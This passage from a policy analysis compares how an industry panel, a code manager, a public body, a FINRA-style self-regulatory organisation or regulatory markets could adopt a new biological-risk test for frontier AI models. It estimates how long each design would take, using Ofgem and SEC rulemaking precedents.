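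No code manager has yet taken a change through the process, so the time range comes from similar cases. The reform of the grid connection queue, which had an independent proposer and government support, gives a fast case of 12 months, with eight for the final reports and four for Ofgem's decision. For a slow case, the same eight months can replace the panel's stage in P272. Adding P272's 22 months for Ofgem's stage and 18 months for preparation gives 48 months.

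### A public body that drafts the code

A public body could propose, draft and adopt the test, and the companies would have no vote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the first day. Blocking releases is a different power from writing rules, but the same agency could hold both.

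The two companies would still comment, supply figures and probably go to court. They could also lobby the ministers who control the body's budget. If the body's staff were busy or unconvinced, neither the research group nor anyone else could put the test forward. Requiring the body to answer outside requests by a fixed date would help.

Ofgem has acted both quickly and slowly. It proposed a licence duty on switching times in December 2013, and the duty took effect nine months later. Its review of gas security, where it could write the rules itself, took 45 months. Adding P272's 18 months of preparation gives 63 months, longer than the panel's worst case. That total probably overstates the risk for one test, because the gas review covered a whole policy and many firms opposed it.

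### Mark Thomas's self-regulatory organisation

The United States uses a fourth design in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for firms that trade securities on behalf of customers. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes copying this arrangement for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require companies to join a self-regulatory organisation if they exceeded certain thresholds, which could cover computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, as that organisation. Each member would have a board seat alongside independent directors approved by the agency,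 and staff on loan from the companies could sit on the committees that write the testing rules. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

Thomas starts from Anthropic's weakening of its policy in February. He thinks competition left the company no choice, and that a rule binding every lab would change that. Membership must therefore be compulsory, as FINRA membership is for brokerage firms, rather than a choice like which stock exchange a company lists on.

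He also gives a biological example. If a model scored above a threshold on the organisation's test for biological risk, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. The organisation could suspend a model released without them and fine the company. If the organisation failed to act, an agency with the same enforcement power could sue.

In the invented dispute, the ten companies would have the votes to adopt the extra test, and the independent directors would probably support it. Under American securities law, the self-regulatory organisation files rule changes and outsiders comment on them, so the research group would have to persuade the organisation to propose the test. The two companies could delay or soften the test in committee, where their own staff might be drafting it.

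The lopsided cost also exposes a gap in Thomas's argument that large companies would have little chance to use the rules against newcomers. He reasons that frontier models already cost billions, so compliance would add little. But the two companies in the example are established developers that release their models differently. The ten could vote for a test partly because it would hurt those two, and it would be up to the supervising agency to notice.

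### Can a minor change take effect at once?

Under Thomas's proposal, full rules would need the agency's approval after public comment, within a deadline of months. Minor changes, including updates to benchmarks and testing methods, could take effect immediately, and the agency would have a period in which to suspend them. He describes FINRA's equivalent period as 60 days, during which the public can comment and the SEC can reverse the change.

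The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* broadly supports this account. It lets a change take effect on filing if the organisation designates it as a fee, an interpretation of an existing rule, or a matter of its own administration. The SEC can add other categories. Within 60 days of filing, the SEC can temporarily suspend a change, and it must then open proceedings to decide whether to approve the change. A suspension does not undo what happened while the change was in force.

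The SEC does use this power, for example to suspend new charges that several exchanges wanted for connections to other firms' data feeds (Federal Register, 2021). The public can have less time to comment than Thomas suggests. One FINRA change took effect immediately under a notice dated 2 November 2026, with comments due by 27 November, 25 days later (SEC, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*).

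A new test costing two companies £15 million each could hardly count as an interpretation, so it would need full approval. Cutting the hours that testers spend on it might count as one. The 60-day period would then be risky for AI, because a company could release a model for download under the weaker test, and the agency could not retrieve the copies by ordering a suspension.

The range of changes that qualify for immediate effect can also grow. The SEC's 2008 *Commission Guidance and Amendment to the Rules* said the agency expected more kinds of changes to qualify. In 2025 FINRA used this route to change the start dates of by-law amendments it had already adopted, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*. If an AI body could change a safety test's start date this way, companies that had lost the vote on the test could still ask for a later start.

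### The deadline for full approval

For an ordinary change, the SEC has 45 days from publication to approve it, reject it or open proceedings, and can extend this by 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the change as approved. The SEC must approve a change if it finds it consistent with securities law and its own rules, and must otherwise reject it.

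In 2026, for example, FINRA filed a contested proposal to amend its rules on underwriting and private sales of securities. The SEC's *Notice of Filing* (2026) appeared on 30 January, and its *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) followed 83 days later, on 23 April, a week inside the 90-day limit. The statute required a decision by 27 September at the latest.

An SEC-style limit would have given Ofgem about eight months to decide on P272, instead of the 22 it took. The limit would have expired two months before Ofgem said it was inclined to approve the change. It could have brought the decision forward by about 14 months, or forced Ofgem to reject a change that it later decided was worthwhile.

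Treating silence as approval is also dangerous when the regulator has few specialists. A proposal to drop the biological test could become law because the agency had not finished reading it in time. This default would be safer if silence counted as approval only for proposals that make tests stricter, and as rejection for those that loosen them.

Even small rule changes at FINRA have not been especially quick. At its first meeting of the year, on 4–5 March 2026 (FINRA, 2026), FINRA's board approved a proposal to shorten the wait before candidates could retake an exam (FindKnowDo, 2026, *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative*). The shorter waits begin on 19 January 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring brokers*), ten and a half months after the board's vote, not counting the drafting before it.

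The slow estimate for the AI test assumes that the companies would take 19 months to draft it, as long as the P272 panel took to reach its recommendation. Adding the SEC's 8-month limit and the same 18 months of preparation gives 45 months.

### What FINRA's critics object to

The main criticism is that the industry has too much influence. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) recounts that in 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market properly and had been unduly influenced by the dealers who set prices there. The settlement required substantial representation for people from outside the industry. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 members, with ten seats for the industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for the public.

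In a filing on 2 November, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now make the enforcement decisions. These arguments are reasonable, but the filing shows that a public majority can come up for renegotiation thirty years after the scandal that produced it.

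An AI version would start with a board weighted more towards the industry. If each of the twelve companies had a seat, as Thomas proposes, the board would need at least 13 independent directors for a public majority. It would then have at least 25 members, the current maximum for FINRA's board.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and researchers compare industry-funded testing with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would fund the work of defining what counts as safe only with non-industry money. In the invented case, the ten companies could then pay for the biologists without paying the people who decided how many hours the biologists should spend.

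Thomas lists further complaints about FINRA, including that it has poor transparency, has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects, and doesn't protect people under investigation against self-incrimination. He thinks the law creating an AI body could fix these problems. He also argues that a dozen members would be far easier to watch than FINRA's more than 3,000, among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid. He says the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses.

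However, the SEC proposed in November to take over a database of securities trades that 29 industry bodies (exchanges and associations) currently run, and to pay for it with public money (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The proposal concerns a surveillance system, not rule-writing, so it is limited evidence against self-regulation as a whole.

Open comment does not always bring in the public either. For a proposal about firms' communications with the public, the SEC's *Comments on FINRA Rulemaking* lists letters from company executives and a memo about a meeting between SEC staff and an investment fund trade association. Comments on an extra biological test would probably come mostly from the companies that had to run it.

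Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, accepts a self-regulatory body as one part of AI regulation but not as a substitute for the rest. American law also limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. Law professor Kevin Frazier takes up this constitutional question in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Thomas's answer to this limit is to give the supervising agency the final word.

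### The version Washington considered

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind. Microsoft's chief executive was among those who endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" (Fortune, 2026). The Trump administration was reviewing a similar plan, under which the body would report to the SEC (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

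In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before release and make passing them compulsory once the method had been shown to work. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult the companies at first and later build its own tests, which the companies could not see in advance.

The research group's test could therefore enter the programme in about three months, far sooner than any of the estimates above. But during the voluntary stage the two companies could decline to run it. Hassabis would also put representatives of open-source developers on the board, which would give the two companies a natural ally.

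### Letting companies choose their regulator

Another proposal, regulatory markets, would have private regulators compete for business. As Thomas describes it, the government would create an expert group to license private auditors and set the safety outcomes companies must achieve. A company would need an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

Any licensed auditor could adopt the extra biological test immediately, with no vote or filing, but the two companies could then hire an auditor that did not require it. The expert group could stop this by checking whether the lenient auditor's clients met the required outcome. Thomas objects that the group would then need its own tests and would repeat the auditors' work. He would have the self-regulatory organisation do the audits itself, or keep private auditors but tell them which steps to follow. Competition might still produce better or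 cheaper tests, which matters when nobody is sure how to run such tests. There are no recorded durations for such a market in frontier AI, so any time range would be a guess.

### Who could do what, and how fast

| Design | Start the test | Stall it | Weaken it | Block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry panel with a veto | Companies; outsiders if the code allows | The two companies, through cost figures; the regulator, by sending the report back | The workgroup, by drafting a milder alternative | The regulator |
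| Code manager | Companies and eligible outsiders; the regulator, through its strategy | The manager or the regulator | The manager, by recommending a milder version | The manager, subject to appeal; the regulator |
| Public body | The body itself | The body's workload; court cases | Lobbying during the consultation | The body, by doing nothing; a court |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation; its supervisor, if the law lets it write rules | Company staff on committees | The committees; later, "minor" changes | A majority of the board; the supervisor |

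Whether these speeds are adequate depends on how often the models change. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 in use by June 2026, when the export controls made it disable the model, and published its document on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The interval was roughly five months, or longer if Mythos 5 came out well before June. Counting smaller models would shorten it, while the pause Anthropic announced on 30 November may lengthen the next one.

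| Design | Fast case, months | Slow case, months | Model releases in that time, at one every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry panel with a veto | 12 | 19 + 22 + 18 = 59 | 2 to 12 |
| Code manager | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 + 22 + 18 = 48 | 2 to 10 |
| Public body | 9 | 45 + 18 = 63 | 2 to 13 |
| Self-regulatory organisation | 10.5 | 19 + 8 + 18 = 45 | 2 to 9 |

The fast cases take similar amounts of time because each involved a small change or had strong government support. The slow cases differ by up to 18 months, but all of them leave the rule several models out of date.

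### Which assumptions matter most

The 18 months of preparation come from P272, where suppliers had to alter their systems and another code had to change first. AI companies might need only three months to arrange the biological test. The slow cases would then fall by 15 months, to 44 for the panel, 33 for the code manager, 48 for the public body and 30 for the self-regulatory organisation. The shortest of these would still span six model releases.

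The self-regulatory organisation finishes before the panel only because of the SEC's deadline, since both have the same drafting time in the estimate. If the regulator had the same eight-month limit under the other designs, the panel would also take 45 months and the code manager would take 34. A legislature that wanted this speed could set a deadline for any regulator without copying the rest of FINRA's design.

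Changing who bears the cost would affect the outcome as well as the speed. If the test cost all twelve companies £15 million, an industry panel would probably vote against it, but the regulator could overrule the panel if somebody had proposed the test. A self-regulatory organisation with an industry majority might never file the proposal. The code manager and the public body could go ahead, but twelve companies with the same objection would be harder to resist than two.

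All four estimates also assume that the test works. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that a single certificate means little for a system that keeps changing. If the biologists' sessions measured the wrong thing, the design that adopted the test fastest would also be the first to give false reassurance.
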